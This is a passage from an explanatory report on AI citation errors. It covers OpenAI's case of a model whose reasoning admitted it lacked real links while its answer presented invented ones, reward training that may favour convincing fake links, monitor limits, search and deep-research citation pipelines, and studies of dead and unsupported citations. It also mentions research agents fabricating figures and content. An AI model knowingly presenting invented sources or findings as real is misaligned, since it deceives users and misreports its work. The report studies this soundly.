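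The two sides are partly discussing different things. OpenAI looked for a hidden aim, such as manipulating the user, and found none. The critics asked whether the answer misled the user, which it could do without one. OpenAI's own definition of deception includes knowingly giving users incorrect information, and the brownie answer meets that definition if the written reasoning is a reliable guide.

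Critics also suggested that training may have been the cause. If the system that scored answers could not open links and did not see the reasoning, it would have rewarded a convincing false link as much as a real one. OpenAI mentions a similar possibility in both cards, that rewarding user satisfaction might lead to inaccurate answers. OpenAI has not publicly described the reward in enough detail to settle the question.

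### Could the model tell that the links were invented?

The brownie example also has an innocent explanation. A model can remember a page's address without visiting it, and Sally's Baking Addiction is a real website with many brownie recipes. "Plausible" can mean "reasonable" as well as "fake", so the model may have been writing addresses that seemed likely to be right, without being able to tell which ones it remembered and which it had made up.

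This reading is possible, but it fits the wording poorly, because the reasoning contrasts plausible links with actual ones. Even if it is correct, the answer should have included a warning that the links were unchecked, including any that happened to work. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of the ways models mislead people, calls this "provenance omission", which means failing to disclose that the model generated information instead of retrieving it.

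Other research suggests that models often contain information that could help separate real references from invented ones. Rao and colleagues describe an earlier study in which models named real papers' authors accurately but gave inconsistent author lists for papers they had invented. However, the inconsistency appears only when someone asks repeatedly, so it doesn't show that the model had this information available while writing its first answer.

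Naboulsi looked for signs of invented references in the internal activity of Tülu 3 8B, a small open model. A probe trained to separate true from false general statements did no better than chance on references. A probe trained on references did much better, with an AUC of 0.89 on questions it had not seen. The model's internal activity differs between real and invented references, at least while it is writing them. But that difference may not affect what the model writes, and Naboulsi declines to conclude that the model knows a citation is fake.

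### How much weight the monitoring can bear

OpenAI reports that its monitor was 92 percent accurate on a small set of examples. If it had wrongly flagged 8 percent of ordinary conversations, it would have flagged more than 8,000, but it flagged only 180. So either its errors on the small set were mostly missed cases, or the set was much harder than ordinary conversation. In both cases, we can't infer from the accuracy figure how many of the 43 cases were genuine or how many others the monitor missed.

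The prompts were synthetic, so the rates in real use may have been different. The method also depends on the model's written reasoning showing what led to its answer, and OpenAI warns that it may not. A model could invent a reference without leaving any trace in its reasoning, and a sentence there about plausible links may not be what caused the false links.

### Ordinary inventions and knowing ones

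Most false references look more like faulty recall than deliberate invention. Of those that failed Naser's strict check, 58.3 percent were probably real papers with wrong details, 31 percent were near misses and 6 percent were outright fabrications. The two GPT-5 models were an exception, with about a third of their failures only loosely resembling any real work. Similarity to a real paper doesn't rule out intent, but we would expect it from a model filling gaps in its memory.

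Sometimes a false reference can't make an answer look better sourced. In *Anthropic is forced to apologize after Claude undercuts its legal team*, The Decoder describes how Claude was supposed to turn a correct link to a real article into a legal citation. Claude got the publication, year and link right but made up the article's title and authors. Anthropic called it "an honest citation mistake". The real article supported the statement that cited it, so the false details added nothing to the filing's credibility.

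In ordinary cases, the evidence suggests that a model asked for a source writes what a suitable one would look like, and whether that source exists has too little influence on the result. Training probably encourages this by rewarding compliance and guesses, and perhaps citations too. However, two models in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) declined many of the requests because they could not supply reliable references.

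In the brownie example, the model's reasoning included a statement that it couldn't retrieve real links, but its answer presented invented ones as real. If that reasoning reflects what produced the answer, it is fair to say the model knowingly misled the user. Even so, the reasoning that OpenAI published is about fulfilling the request and contains nothing about seeming credible.

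## How fast answers, searched answers and deep-research reports get their links

A chat model without search writes every web address from what it learned in training. With search, real addresses appear in its context window, so it no longer has to recall them. Links in searched answers can still be wrong, and the risk depends largely on how an address gets from the search results into the answer. In some systems, the model only marks which page it is citing, and ordinary software adds the address. In others, the model writes the address itself, token by token, where it can make copying errors.

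### One question in three modes

Suppose someone asks how semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, has affected healthcare spending, and wants sources.

For a fast answer, the model sees only the question, the conversation so far and the developer's instructions, and it starts writing within seconds.

Users often get a fast answer without choosing one, because the model decides whether to search. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on recent or changing information, or when the user asks it to look something up. It answers directly when the request draws on stable knowledge, such as established facts or basic science. The question about spending would probably trigger a search, because the figures keep changing. A request for the classic papers on how the drug works might not trigger one, even though models recall references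 much less reliably than basic science.

For a searched answer, the model first writes a search query. The provider's software runs it and puts the results into the context window. The model can then search again before it answers. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a question about cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8. ChatGPT might begin with "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after seeing the results, search for "CHS-114 conference 2025".

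Claude typically needs one to three searches to find a single fact, but a comparison can take ten or more. OpenAI says a ChatGPT search usually takes a few seconds. Anthropic charges developers $10 per 1,000 searches, plus the normal price of the text Claude reads and writes. In Anthropic's sample answer about the mathematician Claude Shannon's birth date, the model ran one search, read 6,039 tokens and wrote 931.

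A searched answer can cite a page that the model never opened. OpenAI lists searching, opening a page and finding text within a page as separate actions in its developer documentation, and only its reasoning models can do the last two. A model that doesn't open the page has only the text that came with the search results.

Deep research starts with a plan. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* explains that the user can edit the plan before the research begins, follow its progress and interrupt it to change the focus. The model then searches and reads repeatedly before it writes a report with citations. OpenAI's sample request for developers is almost the same as the semaglutide question. The request sets the model to very high effort, removes the usual limit on how much text the searches can return, and allows 15 minutes for a reply.

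According to Google's *Gemini Deep Research Agent*, a run can take several minutes. A ChatGPT report took five to 30 minutes in early 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Expands Deep Research to All Paying ChatGPT Users*. When OpenAI launched deep research, it advertised reports that drew on "hundreds of online sources". ChatGPT users don't pay for each report, but their plan limits how many they can run.

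Reading that much text can fill the context window. Anthropic estimates that an average web page takes about 2,500 tokens and the PDF of a research paper about 125,000. OpenAI limits the context window for web search to 128,000 tokens, which at those sizes would hold about 50 average pages or a single paper. A long research run can go through more than that, so the model may no longer have everything it read in its context window when it writes the report.

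Web search and deep research now differ mostly in degree. OpenAI recommends the same model, GPT-6.2 Astra, for both ordinary web search and long research, with a higher effort setting for research. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, describes an intermediate mode called agentic search that takes longer than a quick lookup.

| | Fast answer | Searched answer | Deep-research report |
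|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can read | The question and conversation | Search results as well, and sometimes whole pages | Search results and many whole pages |
| Searches | None | Usually 1–3 for a single fact, 10 or more for a comparison | Many, with no fixed number |
| Typical time | Seconds | Seconds, or longer with several searches | Several minutes or more |
| What the user can see in ChatGPT | No record of a search | Citations or a Sources button | A list of sources used and an activity history |

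### How to tell whether a search ran

A fast answer can contain links too, so a link doesn't prove that the model searched. In ChatGPT, better signs of a search are a Sources button below the answer and citations that show a preview when the user points to them. The Sources button can also list relevant links that the answer doesn't cite. OpenAI says only that searched answers "may include" citations, so an answer without them may still have come from a search. To be certain that the model searches, a user can select Search from the tools menu before asking.

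Developers can see more than ordinary users. OpenAI's system returns an entry for each search and each page opened, and developers can request a list of every address the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. Anthropic reports the number of searches, and Google returns the search queries.

Even then, a particular link may not have come from the search that ran. To check, the developer would have to compare the link with the addresses the search returned.

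### How deep-research models learn to browse

OpenAI has published only an outline of how it trained its first deep-research model. According to its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company trained an early version of o3, a reasoning model, using reinforcement learning on new browsing tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. OpenAI's model learned to search, click, scroll, interpret files and combine information from many websites.

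Some of the tasks had a known correct answer. Others were open-ended and came with a rubric, a list of grading criteria. Another reasoning model graded the responses against the answer or the rubric.

This kind of training rewards finding the right information, but the card does not say whether the grader checked the links. If the grader didn't, training may have rewarded invented links, as critics suggested happened with o1-preview.

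OpenAI says it relies more on search partly to reduce hallucination. On PersonQA, a test about people, deep research answered 86 percent of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 13 percent, compared with 55 and 20 percent for o1. OpenAI says the 13 percent figure overstates the true rate because some of the test's answers were out of date. Since deep research and o1 are different models, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to search.

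There is less evidence that deep research learned to admit ignorance. OpenAI gave it ambiguous questions from a test of stereotyping, for which the correct answer was "unknown". It got 63 percent right, compared with 96 percent for o1. But o1-preview also scored 63 percent, so browsing training may not explain the low score. External testers found that deep research's reasoning sometimes included false statements about which tools it could use.

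This description dates from February 2025. ChatGPT's deep research now runs on OpenAI's latest models by default, and their training may be different.

### Copied links and written links

OpenAI's guide to citation formatting describes a way to cite web pages without having the model write their addresses. OpenAI advises developers building their own products to give every search result a short identifier, such as "turn0url1". To cite a page, the model writes that page's identifier inside a special marker. The developer's software then finds the marker, looks up the identifier in the search results and displays the matching link.

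The model still writes the identifier token by token, but it only has to copy a few characters. If it makes one up, the software can detect that it isn't in the list of results and remove the citation. An invented full web address is harder to detect because it can have the same form as a real one.

OpenAI presumably expects that the model will still sometimes invent identifiers, because in its guide it tells developers to instruct the model never to do so and to check citations before displaying them. Unfamiliar citation formats cause more mistakes, especially when the task is complex or the model is set to low effort. If the model writes the identifier of a different search result, the reader gets a working link to the wrong page.

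OpenAI writes that the markers it recommends closely match the ones its models were trained on. ChatGPT therefore probably uses a similar method, although the guide doesn't describe ChatGPT.

Other providers also keep links separate from the model's text. Anthropic does not count the address, title and quotation in a web citation as text that Claude wrote, which suggests that software adds them. Google returns a list of sources and a second list that matches parts of the answer to those sources. In Google's sample answer about the 2024 European football championship, the first sentence is matched to one web page and the second to two. The links redirect through Google's servers, so readers can't see the final address without opening them.

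These methods protect only the links that pass through them. A model can still write a bibliography from memory at the end of its answer, or mention a remembered web address in a sentence.

*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) treats models as unreliable writers of bibliographic data even when they are connected to a scholarly database and the search succeeds, because a model may change the details of a reference while it processes the results. For example, it could find the right article and then write the wrong co-authors.

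Not every product includes a citation feature. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running AI agents, web search is on by default but has no citation setting, so the model presumably writes the links in its reports itself.

Rao and colleagues describe WebGPT, an OpenAI research system from before ChatGPT, which collected its references from pages it had opened and so could not invent a web address. They contrast it with commercial products, which may write addresses from memory even though they can search.

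### Citations that point to a passage

Some systems link a statement to an exact passage as well as to a document. Anthropic's *Citations* describes how this works with documents that a developer gives Claude. The software divides each document into sentences, and Claude marks the sentences that support each part of its answer. The software then turns those marks into quotations with their locations.

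Anthropic's example is a document that reads, "The grass is green. The sky is blue." When Claude answers that the grass is green, the response includes the first sentence and its position in the document, from character 0 to character 20. For a PDF, it gives page numbers. The software copies the quotation directly from the document, so Claude can't misquote it.

Anthropic also states that the feature will not cite documents or locations that the developer did not supply. According to Anthropic, when developers supply their own search results, each citation carries the title and source they provided. A wrong title in the developer's data will therefore also appear in the citation.

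A citation of this kind shows that the passage exists, but not that it supports the claim or that the document is right.

Some statements may also have no citation. Anthropic tells developers who extract data from documents to check that each value has at least one citation, because the system does not guarantee it. If the prompt asks only for structured data, the answer may contain few citations or none. Claude can't cite a scanned PDF that contains only images of text.

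An earlier version of Anthropic's *Citations* described citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The current version omits that sentence, but the method appears to be the same, so the change may be only editorial.

When Claude opens whole web pages, the developer has to switch citations on. For web search they are always on.

### Where invention can return

The simplest case is a search that finds nothing. Anthropic's search tool returns an empty list if there are no matches and an error if the search fails, for example because the service is overloaded or Claude has used up its allowed searches. The model then has to answer without any new links. It can say that it found no source, but the incentive to guess remains.

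In other cases the search succeeds but the model can't read the page. The version of Claude's page reader that Anthropic documented for its 4.6 models handled only text and PDFs, could not read pages that need JavaScript to display their content, and cut off documents that exceeded a limit set by the developer. The model may then have a real link but only part of the page's text, and anything it adds from memory will appear next to that link.

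A model often can't test a web address that it only partly recalls. Claude's page reader opens only addresses that the user supplied or that earlier searches and pages returned. OpenAI similarly prevents deep research from visiting addresses it constructs. Both companies do this because a malicious web page could otherwise trick the model into sending private data as part of an address. These rules limit only which pages a model opens, so it can still write an untested address in its answer.

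Rao and colleagues suggest that a model writing a long report may also blend the addresses of several pages it has read. For instance, after reading two articles on a news site, it might invent the address of a third in the same format, with a plausible date and title. This would explain why some invented links look so convincing, but the researchers could not see inside the systems to confirm it.

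A model can also fill gaps from memory when the available sources do not cover everything the user wants. *Paper Pilot* (2026), which describes a system for drafting scientific manuscripts, tested this by asking two models to cover topics missing from the sources they were given.

GPT-5.2 covered the missing topics anyway. Of its 135 different citations, 34 (25.2 percent) were false. Seven had an arXiv identifier that does not exist, and 27 had a real identifier with invented authors or dates. For example, it cited "Kwiatkowska et al., 2011" with the identifier of an unrelated bioinformatics paper. Another 41 citations were to real works that it cited from memory. The other, less capable model fabricated less. The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-5.2 trying harder to satisfy a request that the sources could not satisfy.

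They then repeated the test with a gate on citations. Together, the two models gave 168 citations and fabricated none. The models also marked 88 of the 90 missing topics with a note describing the evidence needed, whereas they had marked none without the gate. The samples are small, so the true fabrication rate for either model could be as high as several percent.

### How often links fail

Rao and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of links in searched answers and deep-research reports. They used two collections, which measure different things.

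The first collection, DRBench, has 100 research questions in Chinese and English, with answers that other researchers gathered in 2025. Rao and colleagues extracted every web address from the text of the answers and tried to load it. When a page did not load, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine. They did not count a page as dead if the site refused the request, because many publishers block automated visitors.

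| System | Links | Did not load (%) | Never archived (%) | Stale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
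| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 5.2 |

Depending on the system, 5 to 18 percent of links did not load, and 3 to 13 percent had never been in the archive. Rao and colleagues call the links that were never archived hallucinated. They report collecting 53,090 links, but the ten systems in the table account for only 23,269. The larger number seems to include systems they left out of the analysis.

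The second collection, ExpertQA, has 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields. Three systems with search produced 168,021 links, of which 8.2 percent did not load. The rate was 4.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5 percent for GPT-5.1 and 9.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Rao and colleagues also present these links as citations, but an appendix shows that they took the addresses from the search tools' records of retrieved pages, not from the text of the answers. The models did not write these addresses, so the failures are weak evidence about invention. They show that a system could copy every link correctly and still give readers some dead ones. Rao and colleagues do not report how many of these dead links were stale, so the range of 3 to 13 percent comes from the first collection alone.

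The failure rate in the second collection varied by subject, from 5.4 percent for business to 11.4 percent for theology. Claude's rate was 4.0 percent in mathematics and 17.4 percent in healthcare and medicine. Rao and colleagues suggest that medical pages move or disappear more often because guidelines change and healthcare organisations rebuild their websites.

GPT-5.1's rate also depends on how one counts links to Reddit, which made up 18.2 percent of its total. Reddit blocks large numbers of automated requests, so the researchers checked some of the Reddit links individually and then counted all of them as working. Excluding Reddit links raises the rate from 8.5 to 10.4 percent.

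### What stale links suggest about retrieval

Rao and colleagues use the share of dead links that are stale, meaning the page once existed, as a clue to where a system's links come from. A search index always lags behind the web, so a system that copies links from search results will sometimes return links to pages that have disappeared. About 65 percent of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research were stale, which fits with it copying links from search results.

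The four other OpenAI systems had no stale links. Rao and colleagues conclude that every dead link from these systems was fabricated, and that the systems may have written links without using their search results. The absence of stale links is unlikely to be chance, because the four systems gave 1,421 links, and about 11 would be expected to be stale even at Gemini 2.5 Flash's low rate.

However, writing from memory does not explain the absence of stale links well either. Training text contains many addresses of pages that have since disappeared, so a model that recalled links should also produce some stale ones. The zero could instead come from how the researchers matched addresses. For example, if a search tool had added a tracking code to each link, a search of the archive might have missed pages it held. The split is a useful clue for the other systems, but the result for these four needs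 another explanation or a second check.

### Does deep research invent more links?

Rao and colleagues report that a larger share of links are hallucinated in deep research than in searched answers. When they pooled the links by type of system, 10.7 percent from deep research had never been archived, compared with 4.8 percent from searched answers.

The combined figure for deep research covers only two systems, and one of them, Gemini, supplied 73 percent of the links and about 91 percent of the never-archived ones. Weighting the two systems equally would give deep research an average of 8.4 percent, compared with 5.7 percent for the eight search systems.

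Within each company, the results point in opposite directions.

| Company | Deep research, never archived (%) | Searched answers, never archived (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 13.3 | 4.6–4.8 |
| OpenAI | 3.5 | 5.4–8.8 |

The Google figures are the closest to a fair comparison, since Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in both modes. Its rate was almost three times as high in deep research. OpenAI's deep research ran on a version of o3, while its searched answers came from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, so they differ in model as well as mode.

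The study's statistical test makes the overall difference look more certain than it is. It treats every link as independent, but Gemini's 11,309 links came from 100 reports. A model that writes one address in the wrong format may write many others in the same report the same way.

The choice of systems also matters, because Rao and colleagues excluded other research agents in the collection for lack of usable data. Three of these, including Doubao's deep research, appeared to have invented every link. The researchers took this as a sign that those systems had not searched the web.

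One deep-research agent in the study invented a larger share of its links and another did not, so the study does not show that deep research generally does this. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may limit its reports to pages the model has visited, which would explain the lower rate, but they could not confirm this.

The number of bad links in a report also matters to readers. Gemini's deep-research reports averaged 113 links each, of which about 15 would be never-archived at its overall rate. OpenAI's averaged 41, of which between one and two would be never-archived. GPT-4o with search had a much higher rate of never-archived links than OpenAI's deep research, but it gave only about four links per answer. If its never-archived links were spread evenly, roughly one answer in three would contain one. OpenAI's reports also had a larger share of links that failed to load, for whatever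 reason (10.1 percent), than its searched answers did.

### Errors in the count of invented links

Rao and colleagues describe their rates of hallucinated links as lower bounds, but the errors run in both directions.

Gaps in the Wayback Machine make the rate too high. The archive covers some parts of the web better than others, which could affect the Chinese pages in the collection. New pages are also less likely to be archived. If any of Gemini's links were redirects through Google's servers that had stopped working, they would probably have counted as invented too.

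The rate is too low when an invented address appears to work. Some websites respond to an address that doesn't exist with their home page or an error message, while signalling that the page loaded normally. The archive may also have saved such an error page, and the study would then class the invented link as stale.

The researchers opened 600 of the unclear cases from the second collection in an automated browser to test how many were dead. Of these, 89 percent were live or belonged to working sites that blocked access. This supports their decision not to treat refused requests as dead links, but it doesn't show how many of the never-archived links were invented.

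Some pages may also have disappeared after the systems wrote their answers but before the researchers checked the links, so some links that the study counts as dead may have worked at first.

### Comparisons with search on and off

The best way to measure the effect of search would be to ask one model the same questions with search on and off, then check every link. *GhostCite* tried something similar for scholarly references and found little improvement, but its search setting may not have worked.

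A 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, which Rao and colleagues summarise, found that models answering medical questions without web access gave valid web addresses only 40 to 70 percent of the time. Models with search did not invent any.

Rao and colleagues' results suggest that this second finding was too optimistic, since every system in their first collection had some dead links with no archived copy. Still, 3 to 13 percent is far below the 30 to 60 percent of invalid addresses in the medical study. The two studies used different models, questions and definitions, so subtracting one range from the other would not reliably estimate the benefit. The ten systems Rao and colleagues compared date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra may do better or worse.

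## Real sources that do not support the claim

Tests of deep-research systems find far more unsupported citations, which lead to real sources that do not contain the claim, than invented links.

A source supports a sentence if a careful reader of the source would accept the sentence as written, without adding facts from elsewhere.

### What counts as support

The examples in this table are invented.

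| Source | Sentence that cites it | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| In 2021, 12 percent of homes had a heat pump. | In 2024, 12 percent of homes had a heat pump. | No |
| People who drank more coffee had fewer strokes. | Coffee prevents strokes. | No |
| One page gives a town's population as 40,000. Another gives its library 10,000 members. | A quarter of the town's residents belong to the library. | Not fully |
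| A newspaper quotes a minister who claims that crime fell by 5 percent. | Crime fell by 5 percent. | Only as the minister's claim |

The heat-pump sentence has the right number and subject, so only a reader who checks the year will notice the mistake. The coffee sentence presents a correlation as a cause. Coffee drinkers might be younger or exercise more, which the source does not rule out.

The library sentence combines two pages that don't support it even together, because some members may live outside the town. *CompareDR* (2026), a test of deep-research reports, tells its AI judge to accept joint evidence but not to supply missing premises. If the second page counted only members who live in the town, the two pages together would support the sentence. Both citations would then be good under the scoring rules in *InsightRAG* (2026), a paper on AI-written literature surveys, because removing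 either would leave too little evidence. A test that judges each page separately would reject both citations.

The newspaper article is good evidence that the minister made the claim. If the article disputes the figure, citing it as support for the figure would mislead the reader. The crime statistics would be a better source.

A sentence often contains several facts, and a source may confirm only some of them. *CompareDR* treats this as partial support. It also distinguishes a page that contradicts the claim from one the judge could not obtain. Researchers count these cases differently, which is one reason their results disagree.

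### The 14-model test

In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers tested whether cited pages supported the claims in reports by 14 models. They built a research agent in which each model searched the web and wrote reports with citations, using questions from a set of 130 drawn from two existing collections. Software then matched each sentence to its links and checked whether the links worked. An AI judge assessed whether each linked page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

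The table shows the percentage of citations that passed each check for the 11 closed models.

| Model | Link worked | On topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Codex | 96.9 | 91.9 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9 | 88.3 | 51.8 |
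| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7 | 82.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

For every model in the table, more than 94 percent of the links worked and more than 80 percent were on topic, but only 39 to 77 percent supported the claims they were cited for. Finding a relevant page behind a link is therefore little reason to believe the sentence that cites it. Newer models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored far below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2. The three open models in the test produced a usable report with citations for only 17 to 40 percent of the questions.

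Each closed model was probably tested on 30 questions rather than 130. Their success rates at producing a cited report were 83.3, 90.0, 93.3, 96.7 or 100 percent. Each rate matches a whole number of questions out of 30, and 83.3 percent is impossible with 130. With so few questions, differences of a few percentage points between models could easily be chance.

A true claim with the wrong page attached would fail the check just as an invented one would, because the judge gave a citation zero if the page contradicted the facts, did not mention them or left the matter uncertain. But the judge could pass facts that were merely "consistent" with the page, which is more lenient than requiring the page to state them.

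The judge may also have missed some evidence. When checking whether pages were on topic, the researchers cut each one to its first 5,000 characters, or about 800 words of English. They do not say whether they did the same when checking support. If they did, the judge would have counted any fact further down the page as missing, and the true support rates would be higher than reported. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand to calibrate it, but they do not report how often it agreed with people.

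The researchers ran all the models in their own agent, so the results are not rates for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as products. Those products use different instructions and search tools, and some attach links differently.

### Whether more searching reduces support

Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls two of the models could make. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a search. The table shows the percentage of citations that supported the facts.

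| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, while at least 92 percent of links worked and were on topic at every setting. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload. A model that has read many similar pages may mix up which fact came from which page.

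However, the way they matched links to sentences could also produce a decline. Their software applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. If more searching leads to longer passages, each link has to support more sentences, including some it was never meant for. The software also checks each sentence against one link at a time, so it penalises sentences that need two sources together. A model that has found more sources will probably write more of these.

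The percentages in the table may be based on few citations. The researchers do not report the counts, but the percentages for Claude Opus 4.6 at 10 and 50 calls could come from as few as 39 and 49 citations. The decline also doesn't match the main experiment well, where the leading models made 73 to 211 tool calls. If those are counts per report, GPT-5.4 should have scored well below the 47.7 percent it got, which is higher than its score at any limit of 10 or more calls.

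Support declined for both models across most of the range, so more searching probably reduced it in this agent, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

### Commercial products

For *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues tested products through their public websites in August 2025, putting 303 questions to each. Of these, 168 were loaded questions about public debates, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

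They divided each answer into statements and had an AI judge compare every statement with the full text of every listed source. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose page supports the statement. They excluded the roughly 15 percent of pages they could not retrieve.

| Company | Searched answers (%) | Deep research (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 39.8 (GPT-4.5), 31.4 (GPT-5) | 79.1 |
| You.com | 68.3 | 72.3, or 39.3 in its ARI mode |
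| Perplexity | 49.0 | 58.0 |
| Microsoft | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Google | Not tested | 50.3 |

The researchers summarise accuracy as 40 to 80 percent, though You.com's ARI mode falls slightly below that range. They give Gemini's accuracy as 40.3 percent in the text but 50.3 percent in the table.

In these results, more research did not always mean worse citations. OpenAI's deep research wrote by far the longest reports, averaging 142 statements, and had the highest accuracy, much better than OpenAI's search-based answers. This comparison does not isolate the effect of searching, because the two modes may also differ in training and instructions.

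The paper's other main measure is the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources support, which ranges from 12.5 percent for OpenAI's deep research to 97.5 percent for Perplexity's. These figures look unreliable because, for three of the seven systems in the table, the unsupported share is exactly 100 minus the share of statements that the judge considered relevant, and nothing in the definitions explains why. Even for citation accuracy, the judge agreed only moderately with people (a correlation of 0.62 on 100 examples).

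In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) on the phone maker OPPO's AI team found similar citation accuracy for two leading products. They used FINDER, a new set of 100 research tasks with more detailed instructions than earlier tests. Citation accuracy was 66.0 percent for OpenAI's o3 deep research and 57.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Perplexity's deep research scored only 5.3 percent for citation accuracy in FINDER, compared with 58.0 percent in DeepTRACE. The lower figure is hard to believe because FINDER also reports an average of 29 supported citations per Perplexity report. At 5.3 percent accuracy, each report would need about 560 citations to reach that average, whereas Narayanan Venkit and colleagues counted about eight sources per report. The two FINDER measures may use different averages, but the 5.3 percent is not a safe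 basis for estimating how often Perplexity's citations fail.

### Invented findings in research reports

Zhang and colleagues also classified the failures in about 1,000 reports. The largest category, "strategic content fabrication", covers professional-sounding terms, methods or references without factual support. It made up 19 percent of the failures, which does not mean that 19 percent of reports or statements were invented. They also assume in their definition that the systems do this to create an illusion of rigour, but the classification cannot show why the systems do it.

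The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes two of the cases. One system gave an investment fund's return as exactly 30.2 percent a year over 20 years, although that information is not public. Another listed 24 references, which it described as verified, but several links were dead and others led to review articles instead of the original research. A review may repeat a result accurately, but a reader still has to find the original study to learn how researchers obtained it.

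In some cases, a system could not access a database it had planned to analyse, so it filled the empty section with made-up content instead of changing the plan.

### Working identifiers for the wrong papers

Biomedical papers have an identifier called a PMID, which leads to a record in the PubMed database. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, gave three open models access to biomedical databases and asked them unanswered research questions. Of the 4,863 identifiers the models cited, only about 35 (0.7 percent) did not exist.

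An AI judge then compared each claim with the cited paper's title and abstract. It found that 37.4 percent of the papers supported the claim, 46.7 percent supported part of it and 15.9 percent did not support it. Jeong calls the last group wrong-paper citations.

In one example, a model wrote that vaccine efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 remained about 91 percent. The figure was roughly right, and the model named the right trial in its text, but the PubMed ID it gave leads to an eye study with no mention of a vaccine.

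The 15.9 percent figure is uncertain. A second AI judge, from a different developer, put it at 10.6 percent, and people without medical expertise also flagged fewer citations than the first judge did. The first judge read only abstracts, which could have made the rate too high, since many findings appear only in the full paper. But when it read the full text of 149 cited papers, it classified 16.1 percent as wrong, almost the same share.

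The rate also varied between models, from 13.1 percent for DeepSeek-V4 to 56.7 percent for GLM-5.1, though GLM-5.1 gave only 97 citations that led to a real record. GLM-5.1 was also the first judge, so it does not seem to have favoured its own citations.

Jeong also had a model write reference answers to help prepare the grading criteria. Almost all of the PMIDs in these answers led to real papers, but about 74 percent of the cited papers did not support the claims. If Jeong had treated these answers as correct, other models would have scored higher for repeating bad citations.

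### Why the figures differ

| Study | Systems | Citations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 closed models in one custom agent | 39–77% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Six commercial deep-research modes | 39–79% |
| Zhang and colleagues | o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 57–66% |
| Jeong | Three open models with biomedical databases | 37% fully, 84% at least partly |

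In Jeong's results, 37 percent of the citations pass if a source must support the whole claim, and 84 percent pass if supporting part of it is enough. DeepTRACE also let its judge answer "partial", but does not explain how it converted those answers into passes or fails.

The tests also differ in what the judge could read. A judge with only an abstract may miss a result that appears in a table on the full page. Pages that do not load lower the score only if researchers count them as failures. The choice of questions also affects the score, because a claim about vaccine efficacy is more specific, and easier to get wrong, than a general statement about bottled water.

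These differences mean that no single rate applies to all deep-research systems, but even in the best results for commercial products and leading models, about one citation in five failed.

### Citing by matching names

One possible cause is that a model can cite a page without checking whether it contains the claim. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined how the decision to cite arises inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open chat model. They gave the model one-sentence documents, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", each with a matching question, and told it to add a citation only if it used the document. They then repeated each question with an irrelevant document.

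To find out which parts of the network mattered, the researchers copied internal activity from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to start a citation or to end the sentence. Although the question was identical in both runs, changing the activity at its word "Uganda" was enough to restore or prevent the citation. That activity apparently signaled that the same name had appeared in the document.

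Activity at the answer itself, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on matching names, and that deciding to cite may be partly separate from producing the answer. If so, a model could answer from memory and attach a document that mentions the right country. The document might still support the claim, but the model would not have used it to write the answer.

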